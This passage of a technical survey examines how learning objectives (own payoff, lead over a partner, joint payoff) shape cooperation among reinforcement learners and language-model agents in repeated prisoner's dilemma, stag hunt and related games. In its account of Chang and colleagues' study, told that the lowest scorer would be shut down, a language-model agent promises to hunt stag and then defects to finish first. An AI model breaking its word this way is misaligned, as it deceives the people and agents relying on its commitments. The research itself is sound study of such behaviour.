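Lee and colleagues trained the learning rule itself. In their system, DUOS, a neural network takes the agent's record of the last match and outputs changes to its cooperation probabilities for the next one. The record includes the moves and the agent's own rewards, but not the partner's policy or learning rule. They trained the network to produce high payoffs over 100 matches, with 40 percent of the weight on independent learners, 40 percent on copies of the network, and the rest on partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. A further stage added opponents trained to exploit the network.

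DUOS behaves very differently with different partners. When DUOS played an independent learner, both began by cooperating in about half of all rounds. After 50 matches, the independent learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. To check whether this happened because DUOS kept changing its policy, Lee and colleagues froze the policy after the first match. The independent learner then cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds.

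In *self-play*, where an agent meets copies of itself or agents trained the same way, DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds overall and 99.8 percent of the final rounds. These rates are not clean evidence about the own-payoff objective, because when DUOS trained against copies of itself, Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of the two copies' payoffs. That average is half the joint payoff, so DUOS had a joint-payoff objective for this part of its training.

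They also tested *cross-play*, in which an agent plays with agents trained differently. The table shows average points per round for some pairings, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. M-FOS and SHAPER are earlier learning-aware methods, which in this tournament had trained only against independent learners. The LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's policy from its moves.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
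|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS | LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS | M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| DUOS | Independent learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | M-FOS | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| M-FOS | SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Learning-aware training does not guarantee cooperation. When paired, M-FOS and SHAPER earned little more than two constant defectors would have. Against DUOS, the independent learner earned less than the 1 point per round it could have had by always defecting. DUOS had the highest average score in the tournament, 2.18, although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

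Agents trained with the same method scored very differently depending on their training partners. M-FOS agents trained only on independent learners had nearly the lowest self-play score of all the entrants. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS with a growing share of self-play, pairs of agents averaged 2.99 points per round. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' finding that agents first learn to shape a partner by playing independent learners, and then learn to cooperate by playing each other.

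### Learning from a population of changing partners

Cooperation can also emerge among independent learners that do not account for how their partners learn. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 agents with one-round memory and random initial policies. Two agents played about 10,000 rounds, then each took one small step to improve its own payoff against that partner, and the process repeated. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0.

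When the agents kept the same partner throughout, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1. A few pairs learned to cooperate, but most came to defect. When the agents switched to a random partner before every step, the average payoff also fell at first, but then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

At first, most agents meet partners that don't reciprocate, so they learn to defect, but some remain close to tit-for-tat. A defector that meets one of these agents learns to cooperate more, and still does so with its next partner. As reciprocal agents become more common, cooperating earns a higher payoff than defecting in more and more encounters. The population eventually settles on strategies that reciprocate cooperation and forgive some defections, but not so many that defecting would earn more.

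The recovery depends on how varied the agents' strategies are at the start. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin point out that if every agent starts out always defecting, switching partners will not help. Small groups whose members switch partners do not reliably recover either. In some games, switching partners makes things worse. In the "battle of the sexes", two players do best if one of them gives way to the other. Fixed pairs soon settled who would give way, while agents with changing partners struggled to do so.

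Wolfe and Plotkin found that variation in learning rates can also lead agents to cooperate. In their model, 2,500 agents each played all the others, then simultaneously took a step to improve their own average payoff. A cooperating agent gave up half as much as its partner gained. When all agents had the same learning rate, which sets the relative size of each step, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, the population converged on *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

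The populations with varied and equal learning rates both first went through a stage in which almost no agents forgave a defection. The varied population later reached cooperation because some of its slow learners had started out highly reciprocal and still were when this stage began. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this by changing the learning rates at that point. The varied population still reached cooperation when they gave every agent the same low rate, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when they gave its agents varied rates.

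Wolfe and Plotkin's result with equal learning rates seems to conflict with that of McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, whose agents all had the same rate and still cooperated. Random variation may explain the difference. Wolfe and Plotkin found that adding small random errors to each learning step also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, and they note that such errors could arise when agents learn from a sample of opponents instead of from everyone. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's agents learned from one random partner at a time. An isolated pair still ended in mutual defection when random errors were added.

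### Learning rate and discounting in Q-learning

Two Q-learners sometimes do learn to cooperate with each other, despite the early results of Sandholm and Crites. After each round, a Q-learner updates its estimate of the value of the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count.

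*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which two Q-learners cooperated often when the learning rate α was low and the discount factor γ was high. Some cooperation survived when both were low. When α was high, the learners quickly discarded past experience and became too unpredictable to each other for cooperation to last, so defection took over.

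The discount factor γ must be high because the reward for cooperating comes later. Suppose an agent plays against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If it defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in both rounds. Steady cooperation is better only if 3 + 3γ is greater than 5, so γ must be above 2/3.

The Q-learners in these simulations sustained cooperation with a different strategy, *win-stay-lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Defecting on purpose therefore gains T − R points now and loses R − P points one round later, so cooperation holds only if γ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P).

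Whether this condition can be met depends on the payoffs. The simulations used T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, for which γ only needs to exceed 0.2. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, γ would need to exceed 1, which is impossible for a learner that discounts the future. Evidence that Q-learners cooperate in a mild dilemma therefore does not carry over to the standard one.

The number of partners also matters. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), Q-learners on a grid played with their neighbors. Cooperation was negligible when γ was 0.7 or lower, however many neighbors each agent had. Raising α reduced the highest level of cooperation in small neighborhoods but increased it in large ones, where agents had fewer examples of each situation to learn from.

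Researchers can also mistake a temporary phase for the final result. In some runs in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), two learners appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation for as long as 100,000 steps, but the cooperation was not stable. Other runs began to oscillate only after millions of steps.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measure the share of time that learners spend cooperating. Their agents remember one round and never stop trying random moves, so they keep switching between strategies. Three pairs of strategies can be equilibria: both agents always defect, both play win-stay-lose-shift, or both cooperate only after a round of mutual cooperation. The last is fragile because one random defection ends cooperation until both agents happen to cooperate in the same round.

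How long the agents stay in an equilibrium depends largely on how much higher they estimate the value of the best action to be than that of the alternative. If the two estimates are close, a few unlucky rounds can reverse their order, and the agent changes strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer compared this gap for always-defect and win-stay-lose-shift, and used it to predict which combinations of payoffs and learning settings would lead mostly to cooperation. Their predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

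### One objective, many equilibria

The own-payoff objective does not determine whether agents cooperate, because a long repeated game has many equilibria. Folk theorems show that almost any combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee itself 1 point per round. Steady cooperation at 3 points each can therefore be an equilibrium between agents that maximize their own payoff, and so can many unequal splits. Mutual defection at 1 point each is always an equilibrium. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn, where they start and which agents they play against.

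The agents' initial strategies affect whether they end up cooperating, even when the initial scores are the same. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin compare two pairs of independent learners that both begin with full cooperation. If both agents start as always-cooperate, each learns to exploit the other, and they end up defecting. Two agents that start as tit-for-tat keep cooperating, because neither can gain by defecting.

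The partner's strategy can matter just as much. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of selfish learner against different fixed strategies. Against most strategies, it learned to defect and left its partner with a low payoff. Against win-stay-lose-shift, it learned to cooperate fully, but slowly, and its partner's payoff could dip along the way. Against tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate quickly. Over a long match, tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average payoffs equal whatever the other player does, so the learner could raise its own payoff only by raising its partner's by the same amount.

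## What happens when an agent is rewarded for beating its partner?

Tit-for-tat gives an agent a reason to cooperate if it is trained on its own payoff, but not if it is trained on the payoff difference, because the agent's lead stays the same when both scores rise equally.

### What the lead depends on

In a round of the prisoner's dilemma, one player gains on the other only by defecting while the other cooperates. The lead then shifts by T − S, which gives, over a whole match:

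lead = (T − S) × (rounds in which the agent exploits its partner − rounds in which the partner exploits the agent)

In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) state the same identity for long-run average scores. It has no terms for mutual cooperation or mutual defection because both are worth 0 in the transformed payoff table.

There is an even simpler way to count. Take the number of rounds in which the partner cooperated and subtract the number in which the agent did. Rounds in which both cooperated cancel out, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

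lead = 5 × (partner's cooperative moves − agent's cooperative moves)

Each cooperative move therefore leaves the agent's lead 5 points smaller than defecting would, and the agent can regain those points only if the partner cooperates more as a result. R and P appear in neither formula, so making mutual cooperation more valuable makes no difference to an agent rewarded only for its lead, although it can help own-payoff learners to cooperate.

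Reciprocity has much less force too. Suppose again that a partner cooperates in a fraction q + rx of rounds when the agent cooperates in a fraction x, where r measures how strongly the partner reciprocates. The agent's average lead per round is

5(q + rx − x) = 5q − 5(1 − r)x

Cooperating more often lowers the agent's lead over its partner unless r = 1, the strongest possible reciprocity, as in tit-for-tat. Even then, the lead is 0 whatever the agent does. By contrast, an own-payoff agent in the earlier donation game had enough reason to cooperate whenever r was above 1/3.

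### Why two such agents defect throughout

Suppose that two agents both maximize their lead, in a match that either has a known last round or goes on forever with later payoffs counting for less. They then defect in every round of any Nash equilibrium. The proof takes three steps:

1. Nobody can exploit an agent that always defects, so it never falls behind. Each agent can therefore guarantee itself a lead of at least 0.
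2. One agent's lead is the other's deficit, so the two leads add up to 0. Since neither agent accepts less than 0 in equilibrium, both must get exactly 0.
3. Now suppose that an agent might cooperate at some point, and take the first round in which this could happen. If its partner switches to always defecting, the partner has a chance of gaining 5 points in that round and cannot lose them afterward. Its expected lead is then above 0, so it had a reason to switch, and the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

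Own-payoff agents can avoid this outcome in an endless game by threatening to defect forever after the first defection. This threat doesn't deter a payoff-difference agent, because endless mutual defection is worth as much to it as endless mutual cooperation, and it keeps the 5 points it gained by defecting first.

For the same reason, these agents gain nothing by switching together from defection to cooperation, whereas two own-payoff learners would each gain 2 points per round. Training would therefore not favor the switch for payoff-difference learners, even if the method could coordinate it.

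### The exception when only the long-run average counts

The proof relies on a single 5-point gain having some value to the agent. It has none if the agent is rewarded only for its average lead over an endless match, with no discounting, because the gain is averaged over infinitely many rounds.

Tit-for-tat against itself is then also an equilibrium. Because tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move, the two players' counts of cooperative moves never differ by more than one. No opponent can get more than 5 points ahead of it, so the average lead per round tends to 0. Tit-for-tat also averages 0 against itself, so it is a best reply to itself.

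The two agents cooperate in every round, but neither would lose anything by switching to any other strategy, even defecting forever, so training provides no signal that keeps them at their current strategies. If one of them drifts toward always cooperating, the other gains a reason to exploit it.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search for "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate with their own kind but never let an opponent earn a higher long-run average. A tiny fraction of the deterministic strategies that remember three rounds qualified. So an agent can cooperate without letting its opponent beat it in the long run, at least when future payoffs are not discounted. However, avoiding falling behind is a weaker aim than getting ahead. Any strategy that opens with cooperation can also still lose 5 points in the first round.

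### Tit-for-tat and the advice not to be envious

Tit-for-tat defects only after its partner has defected, so it can never defect more often than its partner and, by the count above, can never finish ahead. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* stresses this, and also that tit-for-tat collected the most points in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament, against 13 other submitted programs. If Axelrod had ranked the programs by matches won, tit-for-tat would have scored zero.

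In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) drew four suggestions for players from his results, and the first was not to be envious. In a passage that the Plexus Institute quotes, he argues that "envy is self-destructive". People tend to judge their success against the other player's because that is the comparison available to them. They then try to remove any advantage the other player has gained, which they can do only by defecting, and this leads to more defection.

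This advice is for players who want a lot of points. An agent rewarded only for payoff difference has not failed by its own measure if it ends up in mutual defection. The advice applies more directly to a designer who wants points but rewards a lead. It also comes from particular tournaments, and results depend on which strategies enter. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds of tournament.

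### One lead, or two separate goals

A designer who wants a strong competitor could also reward an agent separately for scoring high and for keeping its opponent's score low. *Optimal Strategies of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Problem for Multiple Conflicting Objectives* (Mittal and Deb, 2009) used an evolutionary search with these as two separate objectives. This differs from rewarding the lead, even though the lead is calculated from the same two scores.

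But a search with two goals discards different strategies than a search for the biggest lead. In the ten-round match against tit-for-tat, defecting only in the last round (32–27) and always defecting (14–9) both give a five-point lead, so a search for the biggest lead ranks them equally. It would rank a strategy that won 20–10 against some other opponent above both.

With two goals, a strategy eliminates another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The 32–27 plan gives the agent a higher score and the 14–9 plan gives the opponent a lower one, so neither eliminates the other. The search retains a range of compromises, including the high-scoring ones, and can keep improving them. Someone still has to choose one at the end, and so decide how much the opponent's points should matter. Finocchiaro and Mathias later built on Mittal and Deb's work.

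The example is therefore a reason to consider an agent's own score, but it does not show that lowering the opponent's score is worthwhile in itself.

### When researchers wanted a conflict and did not get one

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to evolve attackers and found that two sides in the same world, each with its own score, do not necessarily fight.

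One experiment divided six language-model agents into a Blue and a Red faction. Each faction followed a "constitution", a short list of written rules in order of priority. Over 30 generations, a language model proposed changes to the rules, and an evolutionary search kept the versions that scored best. The model's parameters never changed.

In one environment, agents on an 8 × 8 grid gathered wood, stone and gems for their faction's building projects, and could also attack or steal. A faction's score rose with its progress and survival, and fell when its members attacked each other. The formula had no term for the other faction.

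Blue kept a fixed cooperative constitution. Red started with rules that put sabotage first, but evolved to gather resources for its own projects. Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by generation 7 and then stayed between 0.49 and 0.60, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The correlation between the two scores was +0.088, whereas it would have been clearly negative in a real contest.

Kumar and colleagues then changed Red's objective to its own score minus Blue's, and kept everything else the same. Blue's score became less stable, falling as low as 0.54 in the generations they list. Red's own score also fell, to between 0.21 and 0.46 in those generations, which is lower than at any point in the earlier run.

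Red never took the lead in 30 generations, and it trailed by 0.27 on average. Under the old objective, it could not have trailed by more than about 0.24 once its score had levelled off. Red therefore came no closer to beating Blue when rewarded for doing so, and may have done worse. Each condition was run only once, and each constitution's score came from just two simulated games, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.27 could be chance, though chance is less likely to explain Red's loss of its own points.

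When both factions evolved to maximize their lead, they ended up roughly level, with Red behind by an average of 0.005. Blue's score started at 0.344 and was below zero in several later generations. Such low scores may have a cause other than the new objective, because both factions' scores had also collapsed toward zero in pilot runs with independent scoring.

The rules of the environment also affected the contest. Kumar and colleagues reran the match against the fixed Blue constitution, cutting the success rate for attacks by a single agent from 25 percent to 5 and setting the rate for attacks with an ally nearby at 60 percent. Red struggled to coordinate, and its average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. In another run, both factions evolved, but Red could see what all six agents did while Blue saw only its own three. Red finished 0.415 ahead.

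The other environment was a *public goods game*, in which players pay into a shared pool that is multiplied and divided equally. Here the factions interacted strongly without any change of objective. Agents could pay to punish each other, and Red, which began as a faction of free-riders, learned to contribute something to avoid Blue's punishment. Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782.

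Both factions' scores more than doubled, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game, although Kumar and colleagues describe the shared pool as creating zero-sum pressure. The result looks more like the reciprocity that makes own-payoff learners cooperate. Each faction pursued its own score, and the other faction's response made contributing worthwhile.

### How "highest score wins" changes the game

Kumar and colleagues chose a payoff-difference objective on purpose. In tests of language models, such an objective often comes from a line in the rules or from how researchers count results.

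In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three language-model agents play five rounds of several social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, each pair played for the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, but the researchers also told the agents in the prompt that the one with the highest final score would win. In a high-stakes version, they told the agents that the top player would receive a large bonus and the bottom player would be shut down.

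How ties are handled matters a great deal under such rules. The ordinary version allowed several winners, so three players who always cooperated would all win. The high-stakes version broke ties arbitrarily, so one of the three would still face shutdown, and a player could be sure of avoiding it only by outscoring another.

The same rule can create a dilemma where the points alone do not. In the study's version of the *stag hunt*, two players who both hunt stag get 4 points each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag, and 2 if both hunt hare. An own-payoff agent that expects the others to hunt stag should do the same. In one game that Chang and colleagues print, all three players agreed to hunt stag in the first round, but one hunted hare. It earned 6 points from its two pairings, and the others earned 4 each. If it had kept its word, all three would have earned 8, so it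 gave up 2 points and finished alone in first place.

Ranking agents by score discourages cooperation less when there are more rivals. Suppose, as an approximation, that an agent maximizes its lead over the average score of the other players. Each partner's points are then weighted in its objective by −1 when there is one other player, −1/2 when there are two, and −1/175 in a tournament of 176 strategies like the one Harper and colleagues ran.

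Against tit-for-tat, an agent with partner weight w that defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 in the first round and 5w in the next, instead of the 3 + 3w it would get in each round by cooperating. Steady cooperation is better only if the discount factor γ is greater than (2 − 3w)/(3 − 2w).

| What the agent maximizes | Partner weight w | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 0.67 |
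| Lead over the average of 175 others | −0.006 | 0.67 |
| Lead over the average of two others | −0.5 | 0.875 |
| Lead over one partner | −1 | 1, which is impossible |

Ranking agents by total points in a large tournament is thus almost the same as giving them an own-payoff objective, which helps to explain why cooperative strategies can top such rankings. In a two-player match, the same "highest score wins" rule removes any reason to cooperate. With three players, the ranking matches an own-payoff objective less closely than in a large tournament, because first place depends on the closest rival's score and two players can team up against the third.

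### Relative scoring in the evaluation

An evaluation can score players relative to each other even when the prompt doesn't mention winning. In *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same small language model played each other in different languages. One of the six games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The system prompt described the model as a competitive game player, but the printed English instructions for this game list the payoffs without naming a winner. Cheng and colleagues still counted the higher total as a win, and scored each language by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games.

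By that measure, a 30–30 match and a 10–10 match are both draws. The gap between the strongest and weakest language in this game was 0.74 for one model, Ministral, and 0.03 for another, Qwen. Qwen's figure could mean that its copies always cooperated, always defected, or exploited each other equally often. The measure suits the study's purpose of testing whether a model plays equally well in every language, but it does not measure cooperation.

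*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that in a tournament between language models and classical strategies, the models' wins and score differential both rose as the number of rounds increased. By the identity above, a growing differential means that the models exploited their opponents more often than their opponents exploited them. Treating it as a sign of good play means judging the models by payoff difference, although the prompt only listed the rewards for each round.

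Other tests avoid the problem. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tells each model to maximize its total score over all rounds. It does not define a winner, and it mentions tit-for-tat as one of the strategies an opponent might use.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) records the reasoning of a Gemini model that took its goal to be a high score. The model decided to cooperate first because 3 points per round over several rounds would outweigh a single gain of 5. But it miscalculated the length of the match, assuming that a 75 percent chance of stopping after each round gives an average of four rounds, when it gives only 1.3. An average of four rounds would require a 25 percent chance of stopping, or a γ of 0.75, which is just high enough to make cooperation with tit-for-tat worthwhile. With the stated chance, γ is 0.25 and defecting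 scores higher. The length of the match would not have mattered for an agent rewarded only for finishing ahead.

### Being told to win and being trained to win

Telling a language model to win changes its prompt but not its parameters, so the effect depends on how the model learned to respond to such instructions in earlier training. Training on a payoff difference adjusts the parameters to strengthen whatever behavior has produced a lead, even if no prompt mentions winning.

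Chang and colleagues tested only the first of these. They told agents with a "malicious" persona to win by any means, and agents with a "benevolent" persona to win while valuing cooperation and other players' well-being. The default persona was a competitive game player. Before and after each game, the default agents answered yes-or-no questions designed to measure 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism.

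The effects differed widely between models. When all three players had the default persona, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9 to 19 percentage points higher on all four antisocial traits after play. Qwen2.5-72B scored lower on three of the four and did not change significantly on the fourth. Playing with one malicious and one benevolent agent made the antisocial shift larger in DeepSeek and Llama-3.3-70B.

These results can't establish the effect of the winning rule because no group played the same games with instructions to maximize its own score. The questionnaires also measure a model's answers about itself, which may not match how often it cooperates. The variation between models does suggest that the word "win" doesn't affect every model's behavior in the same way.

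The evolved constitutions fall between the two cases because selection acted on the model's written instructions and left the model itself unchanged. They also show that a hostile objective may not produce hostile behavior. In one grid-world experiment, Kumar and colleagues rewarded Red only for keeping Blue's score low and gave it starting rules that included no productive work. Red did the most damage in generation 5, when Blue's score was 0.129. By generation 30, Blue's score had recovered to 0.492, and Red had reacquired rules for productive work, even though that work earned it no reward.

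The regression disappeared when Kumar and colleagues scored each constitution on five simulated games instead of two. They attribute the regression partly to noisy scores and partly to the language model's tendency to propose productive rules. A simple hand-written program eliminated all of Blue's agents by the eighth turn by walking up to them and attacking, so the task's difficulty does not explain the weak result.

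Developers can also train language models on the games used to test them. TextArena, the public collection of competitive text games that Cheng and colleagues used, supports both. If a developer rewards a model for each win in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a 30–30 match earns no more than a 10–10 match, and the proof above applies with wins in place of points. Always defecting guarantees at least a draw, and an agent that cooperates first gives its partner a lead that the partner can keep by defecting until the end.

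## Does rewarding the joint payoff produce mutual cooperation?

Two agents that both maximize their joint payoff should cooperate with each other, and in most experiments they do. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, moving together from defection to cooperation raises their joint payoff from 2 to 6. The same move doesn't help agents that each maximize their lead over the other, because the lead stays at zero. With some other payoffs, joint-payoff agents may not both cooperate, because another outcome has a higher total or mutual defection remains stable. A joint-payoff agent also does badly with a partner that plays only for itself.

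### When cooperation is the only stable result

To a joint-payoff agent, a round of the prisoner's dilemma can be worth only three amounts: 2R if both players cooperate, T + S if one does, and 2P if neither does. Its best move follows from comparing them:

- Against a cooperator, it should cooperate if 2R is greater than T + S.
- Against a defector, it should cooperate if T + S is greater than 2P.

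If both conditions hold, cooperation is dominant, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round between two agents that maximize the joint payoff. The standard payoffs meet both conditions, with joint totals of 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. Since R is always greater than P, a prisoner's dilemma can violate one condition but never both.

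The result is slightly weaker in a repeated game, where a partner's later moves can depend on earlier ones. With the standard payoffs, an agent that always cooperates still guarantees a joint payoff of at least 5 per round, whatever its partner does. Two joint-payoff agents that average less than 5 are therefore not in equilibrium, since either could do better by always cooperating. This rules out steady mutual defection as an equilibrium, because it yields a joint payoff of only 2 per round.

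### When taking turns pays more

Suppose T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the total is now 6 if both players cooperate and 8 if only one does. A joint-payoff agent should defect on a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Two agents that take turns defecting average 4 points each per round, compared with 3 if both always cooperate.

The objective doesn't require them to take turns, though. If the same agent defects in every round, it earns 9 points per round and the other loses 1, but their joint payoff is still 8.

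The agents also have to settle who defects when. If two identical agents without memory each cooperate with probability p, their expected total is 6p² + 16p(1 − p), which peaks at only 6.4, when p = 0.8. To reach 8, they need something that tells them apart, such as a memory of who defected last. Two tit-for-tat players can get there by accident. If one defects by mistake, each then copies the other's last move, and they alternate from then on. Compared with mutual cooperation, this alternation gives each player an average of one more point per round here, but half a point less with the standard payoffs.

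Some definitions of the repeated game, including the one in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, rule out such payoffs for this reason. Where they are allowed, the rate of mutual cooperation is a poor measure of how well joint-payoff agents have learned.

Larger games can reward a division of labor in the same way. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) tested several learning methods in CleanUp-Lite, where two agents share a small grid with an orchard and a river. Picking an apple earns 1 point. Cleaning the river earns nothing, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, so the total may be highest when one agent cleans and the other picks. Agents trained with QMIX, a method that rewards a team for its total, earned a high total but shared it very unequally. Another method reached a higher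 total with nearly equal rewards, so a high total did not require inequality. The joint-payoff objective just did not penalize it.

### When mutual defection remains stable

Now suppose T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. The total is 6 if both players cooperate, 3.5 if one does and 4 if neither does. If two joint-payoff agents are both defecting and one switches to cooperation, it loses 2 points and its partner gains only 1.5. Neither agent can raise the total alone, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and it gives both agents a higher reward.

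Which of the two they reach depends on what each expects of the other. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p should cooperate if

6p + 3.5(1 − p) > 3.5p + 4(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 1/6. Agents that start by moving at random should therefore learn to cooperate, while agents that start out almost always defecting should stay there.

The stag hunt often has this structure. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a version in which foraging earns 1 point whatever the other player does, hunting together earns each player 2, and hunting alone earns g < 1. It compares selfish agents with "prosocial" agents that weight both players' payoffs equally, which is the joint-payoff objective.

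A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above (1 − g)/(2 − g). The threshold for a joint-payoff agent is half that. If a lone hunter loses 2 points (g = −2), for example, the threshold falls from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. Two agents that start by hunting half the time would then drift toward foraging if they were selfish, and toward hunting if they maximized the joint payoff.

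Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that giving even one agent a higher weight on its partner's payoff makes joint hunting reachable from more starting points. When they trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In the stag hunt, the best reply to a hunter is to hunt, so a selfish partner doesn't undo the benefit as it would in the prisoner's dilemma. Prosocial agents reached joint hunting more often than selfish ones, but not every time.

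The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial could greatly raise the chance that everyone hunted. A single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other. In the *weak-link game*, where each agent chooses an effort level and the lowest level determines what everyone gets, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. Coordination is hard because no agent can raise the joint payoff by increasing its effort alone. If everyone chooses level 2 and one agent moves to level 3, the lowest level is still 2, so the extra effort lowers that agent's payoff without raising anyone else's. Every common effort level is therefore stable, however much the agents value each other's payoffs.

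Agents must also come across the better outcome while exploring. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent, and an agent that met it alone lost points. Two agents moving at random rarely reached the stag together, so making one of them prosocial helped little. In another game, agents could wait for plants to ripen. A ripe plant gave both agents 2 points, and an unripe one gave 1 point to whoever picked it. Making one agent prosocial helped more here because random play often led agents to ripe plants.

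### Q-learners in mixed pairs

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) reports experiments that paired Q-learners with different rewards. "Selfish" agents received their own payoff, and "utilitarian" agents received the sum of both players' payoffs. Each agent saw both players' last moves. Each pair played 10,000 rounds while learning, and Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times in three games. All three games meet both conditions for cooperation to be dominant under joint payoff.

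| Game | T, R, P, S | Totals: 2R, T + S, 2P | Runs in which two utilitarian agents ended up cooperating | Runs in which a selfish agent ended up exploiting a utilitarian one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 5, 4, 1, 2 | 8, 7, 2 | 100% | 56–57% |
| Stag hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 10, 5, 4 | 100% | At most 43% |

Pairs of utilitarian agents behaved exactly as expected from the total payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone, also as expected, and the utilitarian agent kept cooperating anyway. This matches the exploitation that McAvoy and colleagues observed in their simulated pairs.

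The stag hunt figure is odd, because a selfish agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5. The learning schedule may explain it. All agents began by moving at random and gradually did so less often. In the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma, cooperating and defecting both average 3 points against a random partner, so early experience gave selfish agents no reason to prefer either move. Some may have settled on the worse one before they had explored enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting against a random partner averages 3 points and cooperating 2.

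Tennant and colleagues also trained agents to keep the two payoffs in each round equal, a form of the fairness objective. When two of these agents played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting in half of the runs. Mutual defection satisfies this objective as well as mutual cooperation does, whereas two utilitarian agents can always raise the total payoff by moving away from mutual defection.

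A learner can still miss mutual cooperation when both conditions hold. Morri and colleagues trained QMIX agents on the total payoff in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where the total is 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. The agents did not reach full cooperation, even though the researchers had tuned each method to earn the highest possible total. Their own method did reach it, using only an estimate of the partner's payoff. QMIX's failure therefore came from how it learned in this game, since the objective always made cooperation the best move.

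### Language models trained on their own reward

Q-learners start with no habits, whereas language models have already absorbed a great deal of human writing about fairness and cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether further training would preserve cooperative behavior. They used three games of ten rounds each:

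- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. They state at the same time how many items they want. If they ask for more than there are, they receive shares in proportion to their requests.
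- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. Both hands and requests are revealed after the round, so an agent can respond to lies and greed in later rounds.

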